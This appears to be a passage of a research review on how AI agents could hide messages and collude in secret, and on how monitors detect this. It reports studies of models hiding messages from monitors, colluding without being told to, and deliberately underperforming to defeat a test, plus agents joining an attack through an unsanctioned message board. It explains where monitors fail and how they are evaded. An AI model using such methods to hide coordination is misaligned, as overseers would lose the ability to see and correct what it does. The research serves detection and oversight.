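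Text from a language model differs from photographs in this respect. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and ordinary software then draws one at random according to these probabilities, which are the cover distribution. A person who runs an openly available model on their own computer can see the exact probabilities and can agree on a key with a friend. Both assumptions then hold, at least for the text itself, and a monitor that pools the person's messages may find nothing, however many it collects.

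They are much less likely to hold for a model that hides messages in its own text while a company runs it. The model computes the probabilities, but the company's software makes the random draw. To hide something, the model would have to shift its probabilities from one message to the next so that the shifts cancel out exactly over time. This would require a very precise estimate of its usual probabilities in every context. If the shifts canceled only approximately, some divergence would remain and the square root law would apply again.

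The key is another obstacle, because separate sessions start with no shared secret except whatever is in the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. The company has the weights too, though it may not be able to read a secret out of them. Experiments would have to show whether copies of a model can agree on a code without communicating. Ker noted that a system must match the covers in how outputs depend on one another, so reusing a key is also risky. A key used for a thousand sessions may leave a pattern across them that no single session contains.

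So a person with the right software could realistically hide a message perfectly, but a current model acting alone probably could not. This conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement, and it is only moderately reassuring. A small divergence from normal text helps a monitor only if the monitor has a baseline for comparison.

### Why normal text is hard to define

Small errors about what is normal add up over many outputs, just as hidden messages do. On Ker's 14,000 photographs, his detector's readings for clean pictures were too high by only 0.00018 on average. On some other kinds of pictures, such as colour pictures that had never been compressed, the readings were commonly off by 0.005 or more. An error of that size is negligible for one picture, but in a large set it looks exactly like a sender who has filled every picture to 0.5%. As a result, the pooled detectors produced very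 many false positives. Retraining on the right kind of picture solved the problem. If the right kind is unknown, a monitor can instead subtract the largest plausible error, but it will then miss small messages.

The same could happen with the emails. Suppose a company updates its model, and innocent emails now open with "Hi" 50.7% of the time. A monitor that still expects 50% and is set for a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 98% of honest accounts with 100,000 emails each. New instructions from a customer or a change of topic could easily shift a model's word choice by more than 0.7 percentage points.

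A monitor could try to measure the distribution of normal outputs separately for each model. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, because collecting examples of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which examples contain nothing hidden. Samples from another model are a poor substitute, because ordinary reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods.

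Researchers often ask a second language model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues point out that this check can miss hidden messages that look normal and flag strange text that is only a harmless by-product of training. Their example is the odd wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which could be a hidden message or a by-product.

Anthropic has used a test that doesn't need a cover distribution. It has another model paraphrase a collection of reasoning transcripts, then trains one copy of a base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, the original wording may have contained something useful that paraphrasing removed. This is a pooled test, with one result for the whole collection. Anwar and colleagues consider that result hard to interpret either way. The test can miss a code that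 survives paraphrasing or that the base model fails to learn, and a clumsy paraphrase can cause a false alarm by removing legitimate reasoning steps.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a text enables its readers to do. People hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help a reader who can decode it more than one who can't. They compare two readers. The Receiver is the model suspected of using the code, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are the improvements that the text brings to the Receiver and the Sentinel, the steganographic gap and its normalised form are

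$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose a piece of reasoning raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap between their gains is 30 percentage points. Dividing this by the Receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the useful information is available only to the Receiver. In principle, this measure works even when the message is perfectly hidden, because it does not depend on the text looking unusual.

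Current models are not very good at steganography, so the experiments mostly simulate it. In one experiment, the Receiver read ordinary reasoning while the Sentinel read a copy with some words encoded in a simple cipher. When both were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were encoded to 1 when all of them were.

In a more realistic experiment, models learned to track a series of coin flips using code words in their reasoning. One model used no code words, one used a small set and one used a larger set. With the large-set model as Receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel was the model without code words and 0.29 when it was the small-set model. With the small-set model as Receiver and the model without code words as Sentinel, the gap was 0.70. It was about zero when both readers were the same model. The Sentinel lacked two of the Receiver's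 code words in both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, so the gap doesn't depend only on the number of missing words.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. When the cipher left numbers readable, a Sentinel could still use the reasoning to answer maths questions, and the gap was near zero. On the same texts, the gap was large when the task was to detect whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. Monitoring therefore requires guessing what a hidden message might be for.

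The gap also distinguishes a secret code from an open one. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The tone carried information about the decision, but an untrained model could use it just as well as the trained one. Both predicted the decision with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. A monitor that checks only for steganography would pass these summaries, although they are plainly discriminatory.

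The gap has weaknesses as a monitoring tool. A Receiver that recognises the test can remove the gap by deliberately doing badly. A poorly prompted Sentinel creates a gap even when there is no code. The test also misses messages that become useful only later, which is a serious limitation if one session leaves a message for another to use next week.

Measuring a small gap also takes many outputs. Suppose that, given the text, the Receiver is right 51% of the time and the Sentinel 50%, and their errors are independent. By a standard sample-size calculation, a monitor needs about 50,000 texts to detect this gap with 80% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It needs about 500 for a gap of 10 percentage points. The number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, for much the same reason as in the square root law.

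Anwar and colleagues gave the Receiver and the Sentinel one piece of reasoning at a time. A monitor could in principle give them a bundle of outputs from different sessions and test whether it helps the Receiver more than the Sentinel, but the paper reports no such test. Ker, Zakaria and colleagues, and Dworetzky and Fridrich all measured pooled detection on images rather than language-model text, so their results are only an indirect guide to how many transcripts a monitor would need.

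## Whether separate copies of a model can share a code

To pass a hidden message from one session of a model to another, the sessions need a reason to coordinate, a shared convention for reading the message, the skill to write and read it, and a place where one can leave it and the other will find it. Researchers have measured the skill in detail, but they know much less about whether copies share a convention before they communicate.

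### A reason to coordinate

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, give a short argument for why agents might collude in secret. Suppose an agent's objective is the sum of a main goal $g$, such as growing an investment portfolio, and a term $h$ for obeying conditions, such as not committing fraud. If collusion helps with the main goal and only open collusion gets punished, then

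$$g(\text{secret}) = g(\text{open}) > g(\text{honest}), \qquad h(\text{secret}) = h(\text{honest}) > h(\text{open}).$$

Secret collusion scores highest when the score includes both a gain from colluding and a penalty for getting caught. If honest agents score 10, collusion adds 3 and getting caught subtracts 5, then open collusion scores 8 and secret collusion scores 13. Optimising for a badly specified objective is enough to produce secret collusion, even if the agents don't want to deceive anyone.

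The argument assumes that nobody catches secret collusion. If a monitor catches it with probability $p$, the expected score is $13 - 5p$, which drops below the honest score once $p$ exceeds 60%. A monitor that is far from perfect can therefore remove the incentive to collude. However, if developers train with that penalty, they also reward any collusion the monitor misses.

Hidden messages have emerged in practice as an unintended result of badly specified rewards. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Hidden in Plain Text* using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and adapts to a reward. In one version the training changed the model's weights, and in the other the model learned from feedback in its context. Neither monitoring the outputs nor paraphrasing the messages fully stopped the hidden messages. Motwani and colleagues explain that paraphrasing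 is weak because it changes the wording but not the choice of what to say, and that it often makes the agents worse at their task.

The models in these experiments had feedback to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about whether two ordinary copies would settle on a code by themselves. It does show that a developer can unintentionally give models a reason to hide messages.

Baronchelli (2026) notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that some of the OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board recognised their group's attack as wrong but joined in because helping the group seemed useful.

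### The skill to hide a message

Motwani and colleagues built a test framework called CASE. It tested single models on component skills, such as simple encryption and estimating their own word probabilities. It also tested groups of agents that talked to each other, often while a monitor read the conversation. Other tests used scenarios modelled on real life, including one in which a model had inside information about an investment and could covertly reveal it to a user.

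GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, but the models could still perform only some cryptographic functions and had limited ability at steganography that leaves no statistical trace. Motwani and colleagues worried more about the trend than about the models' current abilities, because the ability to hide messages grew faster than the ability of equally capable models to catch them.

*NEST* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which OpenAI's o1 model was told to hide messages. The messages held at most about 4.6 bits, only enough to pick one of 24 possibilities. When o1 colluded, it tended to use hints that an insider would understand rather than true steganography.

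Current models can hide far more. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) asked frontier models to hide a sequence of ten values in their answers to ordinary user questions. In the harder version, each value was one of five symbols, giving nearly 10 million possible messages, or about 23 bits. The prompt explained the hiding method and gave two worked examples. In a variant, the models designed their own method.

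Another model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the monitor and rated how suspicious each answer was from 1 to 10. Schulz and colleagues counted a score of 3 or less as covert. Several combinations of model and hiding method were both accurate and covert, and accuracy stayed near 100% for all ten values. These tests excluded Anthropic's Claude models because of safety refusals. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, learned to hide a five-value message almost perfectly after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, even though it received less reward for answers the monitor rated as suspicious.

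GPT-5-mini judged each answer separately and, when the prompt supplied the method, received only the opening sentence or two. A monitor that pooled answers would have had a better chance of catching a model that used the same method in every answer, because pooling works best when a channel is used consistently.

Hiding reasoning is much harder than hiding a message. In hidden reasoning, a model works through one problem step by step in text that appears to be about another. Almost no frontier model could do this both accurately and covertly. The models encoded the first few values correctly and guessed the rest, which suggests that they had worked out the early values internally and merely wrote them down. After 760 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B still encoded only 69% of the values correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

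One exception was when the visible task was a packing puzzle, whose answer involves many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 then got the hidden problem right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. A much larger Qwen model also learned to use a hiding method described in its prompt when Schulz and colleagues rewarded it only for getting the final answer right.

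Hidden reasoning is difficult, which helps monitors. An agent that must plan in writing before it hides a message will probably leave the plan in its transcript, where a monitor that reads the reasoning can find it. Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. *NEST* adds weak evidence from an experiment in which Claude 3.7 was trained to use paraphrased reasoning and showed no sign of encoded reasoning.

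A developer can also look inside the model. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to hide four-character secrets in their answers, with 81 million possible secrets. The models' scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by only 0.8% to 6.4% on average, so those tests would probably not have revealed the hidden secrets. Probes on the activations detected every model in the paper's first set of experiments, with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. The method compares each suspected model with its unmodified original. A company has that original if somebody tampered with its model, but may not have one if the behavior developed gradually during the company's own training.

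### A convention without a conversation

In nearly all these tests, the experimenters told the models how to hide the message. Without such instructions, two isolated sessions would have to independently make the same choices about how to hide it.

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Such an answer is now called a focal point, or Schelling point. It needn't be the best choice, as long as each person expects the other to pick it.

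Copies of a model have an advantage over strangers. Motwani and colleagues distinguish an agent's local knowledge, which is in its context, from its global knowledge, which is in its weights. Two copies share all their global knowledge, so whatever seems obvious to one probably seems obvious to the other. They also share arbitrary habits. If one copy picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and another agent picks it with probability $q_i$, the chance that they match is

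$$\sum_i p_i\,q_i.$$

Two agents that each choose at random from ten options match 10% of the time. Two copies of a model that each pick the same favourite 70% of the time, and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine options, match 50% of the time. Two different models that are equally predictable but have different favourites match only about 6% of the time. Copies can therefore converge without trying to coordinate, and they may converge more often if each also reasons about what the other will choose.

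According to Motwani and colleagues, two sides that share a code must agree on the set of possible messages, how to write them and how to read them. If a code depended on three independent choices like the one above, two copies would agree on all three about 1 time in 8, and two different models about 1 time in 5,800. The sender would also get no confirmation that it had guessed right. In theory, full coordination requires common knowledge, in which each side knows the convention, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Motwani and colleagues think that approximate common knowledge may be enough in practice.

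Models can reportedly find simple Schelling points, but the closest thing to a measurement of a shared code comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three small commercial models write 7,200 texts, each hiding a short message according to one of six rules. Most rules said how to transform the message but left the models to decide how it should appear in the text. In 706 texts, Tailor and colleagues could reconstruct the message from a pattern that the instructions had not specified. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 675 of these. The same reconstruction methods found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

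They then gave all three models the same texts and the original rule, but no description of the pattern. The table shows how many messages each model recovered.

| Texts | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unspecified pattern (158) | 157 | 19 | 1 |
| Second unspecified pattern (162) | 158 | 1 | 1 |
| Third unspecified pattern (146) | 138 | 20 | 0 |
| Message visible in a standard computer format (87) | 87 | 87 | 86 |

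Gemini had written 153 of the 158 texts in the first row, so a fresh copy of Gemini was mostly reading texts by other copies. It seems to have looked for the message where they had put it. This could mean that Gemini's copies share a convention, or just that Gemini is better at finding patterns.

A follow-up test on 72 of Gemini's texts helps separate the two explanations. When Tailor and colleagues told Claude Haiku how to extract the symbols, it recovered 57 messages, up from 5, so it had most of the skill and had mainly lacked the convention. GPT-5.4 mini improved only from 16 to 30, so it seems to have lacked some of the skill too.

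The evidence that separate copies can share a code is suggestive at best. Claude Haiku wrote only 23 texts with unspecified patterns and GPT-5.4 mini only 8, too few for a proper test in which each model reads texts by each of the others. Gemini also guessed some messages, apparently by correcting odd-looking ones to likely words. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the changed one in only 4. Every reader was also told that there was a message and which rule the writer had received, information that an isolated session would not have.

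If copies do share conventions, monitors could use this, because the best reader of a model's hidden messages may be another copy of that model. The developer can run as many copies as it likes, so a monitor could show a copy some suspicious outputs and ask what they contain. However, a copy with a reason to collude could also have a reason to withhold the answer.

### Conventions that form through contact

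Agents that can communicate don't need to guess a shared code. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) show that two agents with no shared secret could in theory agree on one within an ordinary-looking conversation. Conventions that aren't secret form even more easily. Baronchelli has studied them using the Naming Game, in which players meet in pairs, propose names for something and remember what worked. The whole group can come to use one name even though no player leads the group or sees all of it. He and his co-authors found this in simple simulated agents, in people and later in language models. The groups of language models sometimes developed a bias that their members did not have individually, so testing a single copy can't fully predict what a group will settle on.

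Agents that start without a shared vocabulary can take many rounds to agree on one. In a case study from *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents had to name five unfamiliar objects. They coined many words at first, and two of the agents had no successful exchange until round 35. By round 200, the group had a single word for each object. A monitor with the full record could have tracked the vocabulary as it formed.

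Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen, a platform for studying when such vocabularies become unreadable. In one scenario, a stranger tries to save a sick alien by describing its symptoms to a distant doctor, who replies with instructions. The alien gets worse while they communicate, which rewards short messages.

*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that the agents had no need to depart from English when they had a generous limit of 2,000 seconds. With a limit of 150 seconds, most runs failed, including nearly all of those in which the agents couldn't discuss the previous round afterwards. *GlossoGen* argues that most people would struggle to decode the messages from the successful runs without a lot of time and context. The agents were only trying to be quick. They seem to have worked out their conventions in the discussions between rounds, so those would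 be the most useful thing for a monitor to read.

### Is slang a code?

In September 2026 newspapers reported that AI agents had invented their own language. The source was *Emergence World 2*, a report by the New York company Emergence. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes the experiment. Emergence ran eight simulated worlds with ten agents each for 16 days. In seven worlds all the agents ran on the same model, and the eighth had a mixture of models. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news, and nobody told them to invent expressions.

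Within days the researchers could no longer understand many of the messages. The share they couldn't understand approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, and exceeded 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world and stayed below 5% almost the whole time in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day. Agents used one phrase, "ledger remembers who", nearly 5,000 times to warn that no action would go unpunished.

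The headline's claim that the agents meant to shut humans out goes beyond the evidence. Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown the agents deliberately hid anything or invented an entirely new language. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Emergence also ran each world only once, so the differences between models could be partly due to chance.

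The slang is a code in the sense that only insiders know what it means. It isn't steganography, because the messages looked bizarre rather than ordinary. It is collusion only if the agents used it for a purpose their operators had not allowed. A monitor would easily notice the slang but might be unable to tell harmless slang from harmful plans.

Pooling transcripts helps with this problem. In the GPT world, "clean null" came to mean a verified absence of a signal that itself counts as evidence. Someone who read one transcript would probably not work that out, but the agents used the phrase 863 times, and the researchers deciphered it. They also deciphered "name-first", which appeared 1,065 times and was the Claude world's term for putting one's name to a claim to take responsibility for it. They could not decipher other phrases, such as "mouthless action-change", even though they had observed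 the whole simulation. Some of these may mean nothing to the agents either. One way to check is the steganographic gap, which tests whether a message helps an agent from that world more than it helps an outsider.

The experiment provides little evidence about isolated copies, because its agents interacted for days. A new session without their history could presumably not interpret "clean null". Shared weights may still make slang develop faster. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, relays that agents adopted less slang when different models took part, as one would expect if copies tend toward the same expressions. But the mixed-model world was run only once, and its agents still coined "cold read", meaning an independent check to settle a dispute, and used it 1,472 times.

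Agents that interact for a long time don't always develop slang. *SCARCE* (2026) looked for changes in the private reasoning of negotiating agents in a long-running coding system. The agents' behaviour changed but their phrasing barely did, and the share of new vocabulary fell from about 50% to 12%. Private reasoning may be a poor place to look for slang because it has no audience. An operator would also want to track the messages between agents.

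Slang also makes hidden messages harder to find, because a monitor has no stable baseline when a group's vocabulary changes from week to week. An odd phrase attracts little attention when many other messages contain odd phrases too.

### A place to leave the message

A shared code is useless to sessions that can't exchange information. Motwani and colleagues largely assume that agents can do so, since theirs share channels and message logs and can use outside stores of information. Companies often connect sessions on purpose, because agents that work as a team need to see each other's results.

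The sessions also have to find the same place, which is another focal-point problem, and copies of one model may well look in the same spots. They can make contact without a channel that somebody set up for the purpose, as the OpenAI agents did when they discovered their message board.

An operator controls this condition more directly than the other three. It can list the places where one session writes and another reads, close those that nobody needs, and log the rest, whereas it can't easily inspect a model's reasons or the conventions in its weights. A pooled monitor can use the log to see which session wrote each item, which sessions read it and what they did next. The log won't cover places outside the operator's systems, such as a public website that two agents can edit, or text that a user copies from one session to another.

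## Detecting collusion from the behaviour of a group

A log of who wrote and read each message doesn't show which exchanges were innocent, because harmless-looking messages can carry a code. Mathew and colleagues found that such codes can emerge without anyone asking for them. When agents collude, however, what one does depends on what another does, beyond anything their shared task explains. A monitor can look for this dependence in the group's behaviour without knowing the code or the cover distribution.

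### When agreement is suspicious

Suppose two agents each choose between two options in 20 rounds, and their choices match in 16. If they chose independently and with even odds, each round would be a match with probability one half, and the probability of 16 or more matches would be

$$\frac{\binom{20}{16}+\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{6196}{1048576} \approx 0.006.$$

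Honest agents can agree often without coordinating, because they follow the same evidence. If two honest copies of a model read the same files and each independently picks the better-supported of two options 90% of the time, their choices will match in 82% of rounds on average, or 16 to 17 out of 20. A monitor that assumes honest agents choose with even odds could mistake this agreement for strong evidence of collusion.

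A fairer test asks whether the agents are independent once the evidence is taken into account. If $a$ and $b$ are their choices and $e$ is the evidence they both saw, honest agents should satisfy

$$P(a,b \mid e) = P(a \mid e)\,P(b \mid e).$$

A monitor rarely knows these probabilities, but it can compare the suspects with other agents that saw the same evidence. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, defines a permutation test that can serve this purpose. The monitor computes a statistic $g$, such as the number of matches between two suspects, then shuffles the agents' identities many times and recomputes it. If $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the mean and standard deviation over the shuffles, the result is

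$$z = \frac{g - \mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}.$$

Suppose six copies of a model judge the same 20 cases, and two copies suspected of colluding give the same answer in 16. Within each case, the monitor reassigns the six answers to the six copies at random. If all six answers are the same, the two suspects match after every shuffle, so the case provides no evidence either way. If the answers split four to two, a random pair matches with probability 7/15.

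If 8 cases were unanimous and 12 split four to two, the suspects would match 13.6 times on average, and about 14% of shuffles would produce 16 or more matches ($z = 1.4$), so 16 matches would be unremarkable. If all 20 cases split three to three, the suspects would match 8 times on average, and about 0.03% of shuffles would produce 16 or more matches ($z = 3.7$), so 16 matches would be very suspicious.

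The test is valid only if honest agents are interchangeable. Two agents with the same unusual instructions may match often without coordinating, so the monitor should shuffle only among agents with similar roles, instructions and memories. The test also can't detect collusion by the whole group, because no other agents are left for comparison. If the monitor picks the best-matching pair after seeing the data, it has to correct for the number of pairs it compared. Six agents form 15 pairs, so a result with a probability of 0.006 for one pair may occur in at least one of the 15 as much as 9% of the time.

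Ghanem also proposes measuring, over repeated runs, the mutual information between an agent's output and an outcome, such as which supplier wins a contract. An honest low bid also affects who wins, so the measurement is informative only when compared with honest runs, which Ghanem uses to set the alarm threshold.

### Testing again after every round

A monitor that repeats a test after every round risks a false alarm each time. *Audit the Whisper*, a 2025 detector by Tailor, addresses this with a sequential test, which controls the false-positive rate over the whole period of monitoring. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) report in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that the detector combines several text-based tests over repeated runs with fixed groups of agents. Ghanem notes that it needs only the agents' traces but covers a fixed family of hiding schemes and environments without tools.

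Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, explain a general way to build such a test. The monitor starts with $W_0 = 1$ and updates it after each round:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,E_t, \qquad \text{with an alarm when } W_t \ge 1/\alpha.$$

The factor $E_t$ measures the evidence from round $t$, and its average must be at most 1 when nobody colludes. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$, however long the monitor watches.

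In the example with two options and even odds, a monitor might suspect that colluders match 80% of the time. Each match then multiplies $W$ by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each mismatch by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 16 matches and 4 mismatches, $W$ is 47. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 100, so the monitor would keep watching, unless an early run of matches had already set off the alarm. A single test planned for round 20 would have set off the alarm, since its p-value of 0.006 is below 1%. Five more rounds at the same rate would bring $W$ to 124, so a monitor that is free to stop at any time needs a few extra rounds.

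### Who gains from the outcome

If an operator can score the result of a task, it can also check who benefits when the result is poor. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, had groups of agents assign software tickets, schedule meetings or transfer hospital patients. The agents talk, then each chooses an action $x_i$, and a formula gives each a score $r_i$ that can depend on everyone's choices. The group is supposed to maximise the total score. An agent's regret is the number of points it missed by not taking its own best action, with the other agents' choices $x_{-i}$ held fixed:

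$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

For a suspected coalition $S$, the coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{1}{|S^c|}\sum_{i \notin S}\delta_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\delta_i.$$

If two suspects miss 1 point each and the other two agents miss 2 and 4, the averages are 1 and 3, so the advantage is 3 − 1 = 2. Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5.

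In the main experiment, two agents with ordinary cooperative instructions had a private channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models compared with runs without the channel. When the instructions told the pair to maximise its own joint score, the advantage rose in 15 of 19.

Nakamura and colleagues call the first result unprompted collusion, but the evidence for it is weak. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, the advantage would rise for 11 or more models about a third of the time, and for 15 or more about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate. More communication may improve planning even without collusion.

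The conversations often did not match the actions. Without the instruction to favour the pair, the conversation rating rose by a full point in only 2 of the 19 models, although the pair gained an advantage in 11. Other agents wrote plans to collude but often acted cooperatively anyway, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor would flag these agents from their messages alone but miss them if it looked only at results.

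Overall performance can also fail to reveal collusion. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources usually gained an advantage while the whole group's regret stayed at its normal level, 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring only the coalition's advantage can miss sabotage. When the experimenters told such a coalition to damage the group's result even at the coalition's own expense, the group's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3, but the colluders gained no advantage.

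The larger limitation is that the monitor needs the suspected agents to be identified in advance, and Nakamura and colleagues assume that they are. Six agents can form 56 coalitions of two to five members, and some are likely to look advantaged by chance.

### Who reacts to the wording

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, October 2026) describes a test that intervenes in the agents' messages. Denamganaï reasons that if a message carries a code in its wording, the intended partner should react to the exact words, while an uninvolved agent should react only to the meaning.

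The monitor takes a prompt that the partner received and replays it to fresh copies of the partner's model, with the speaker's message either unchanged or paraphrased. It does the same with an outsider, which is a copy with the partner's role and the public history but without its private instructions and notes. Let $\pi_L(a \mid z)$ be the probability that listener $L$ takes action $a$ after message $z$, given the rest of its prompt, and let $z'$ be the paraphrase. The listener's sensitivity to wording is the total variation distance between its two sets of probabilities, averaged over turns $t$:

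$$\mathrm{PL}(L) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_L(a \mid z_t) - \pi_L(a \mid z_t')\big|\right].$$

The test statistic is the partner's sensitivity minus the outsider's:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{PL}(\text{partner}) - \mathrm{PL}(\text{outsider}).$$

Suppose the partner raises its price 90% of the time after the original message and 40% after the paraphrase, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so its sensitivity is 0.5. If the outsider's rates are 50% and 45%, its sensitivity is 0.05, and the gap between the two sensitivities is 0.45. Two honest copies with the same evidence should pass this test however often they agree, because rewording affects both in about the same way. The monitor estimates the probabilities from a few replies, which vary by chance, so Denamganaï subtracts the difference found between two batches of replies to the unchanged message.

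Denamganaï tried the test in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the same DeepSeek model. A script wrote one seller's messages, and in some markets another seller had private instructions for reading a code in their wording. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

| Condition | Partner-outsider gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged by Claude Haiku |
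|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | 9 of 10 |

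The last two rows come from different hours in the same ten markets. Claude Haiku flagged even the markets without collusion because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only the scripted seller's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

The gap clearly separates the markets with a code from those without one, but it detects a private channel rather than collusion in general, since sellers with a joint reward can collude without a code. The test also misses codes that depend on the choice of what to say, which paraphrasing doesn't remove either. Denamganaï supplied the code, and the colluders had no information about the test.

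If copies of a model share a convention through their weights, the outsider may understand it too, which would shrink the gap. Denamganaï suggests repeating the test with another company's model as the outsider. A larger gap in that test would indicate that the convention is in the shared weights.

### Reading every agent's activations

On a platform where several companies run agents, no company can look inside another's models, so a monitor has only their visible behaviour. A company that runs every agent itself can also read their activations. Rose and colleagues tested this approach with a benchmark called NARCBench, released in April 2026. It has three environments:

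- **Core** has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine and finance. Four agents form a committee and vote between two options. In half of the 100 runs, two agents have instructions to steer the vote and a private channel in which to plan.
- **Transfer** has 72 runs of six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and framing news stories.
- **Stego** has 40 runs of a blackjack game. In half of them, two players agree on secret signals beforehand and use them in their table talk.

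Rose and colleagues trained a probe on Core to tell colluders' activations from those of honest agents. The probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and they compared five ways of deciding whether a group is colluding. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs, and doesn't use the scores. The other two feed several features of the group into a trained classifier.

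None of the five statistics was best in every case. Rose and colleagues had expected this, because the best statistic depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one stands out. Taking the highest score works well when one agent stands out a lot, and averaging the scores works better when several stand out a little.

Deception Split also assumes that there are exactly two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman avoid this with a scan statistic, which tries every possible group of suspects $C$ and picks the one with the largest value of

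$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/|\text{rest}|}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is an average suspicion score. With scores of 3.1, 2.9, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, the top agent alone gives 2.1, the top two give 3.2 and the top three give 2.3, so the monitor names the top two. For any given group size the best group is simply the highest-scoring agents, which makes the search fast.

On Stego, the best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in each of the four open-weight models tested, although the probe had been trained only on committees. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding games, even with examples from the probe's training data. But Stego has only 20 honest games, so a detector with no false alarms on them could still have a true false-positive rate of about 14%. Reporting the best of five methods also somewhat overstates how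 well a monitor would do if its method had to be chosen in advance. On Transfer, the best method in a test with Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-positive rate.

The results were also much weaker when agents colluded without being asked to. Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug stops them from sending enough information for a proper check. By the paper's count, at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. The best method had an AUROC of 0.73, Activation Alignment had 0.64, and the other three were no better than guessing.

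Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications and later reflections, and found that they put the coordination into words in only 2 of those 229 episodes. Reading transcripts may miss nearly all such collusion, or most of the episodes may not have been deliberate collusion. Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the agents colluded or just judged badly.

Mohsin and Rahman got a very different result on episodes released by the task's original designers. Their probe did no better than guessing, but a simple word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. How well a text monitor works therefore depends heavily on which text it reads.

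### Language-model judges with and without memory

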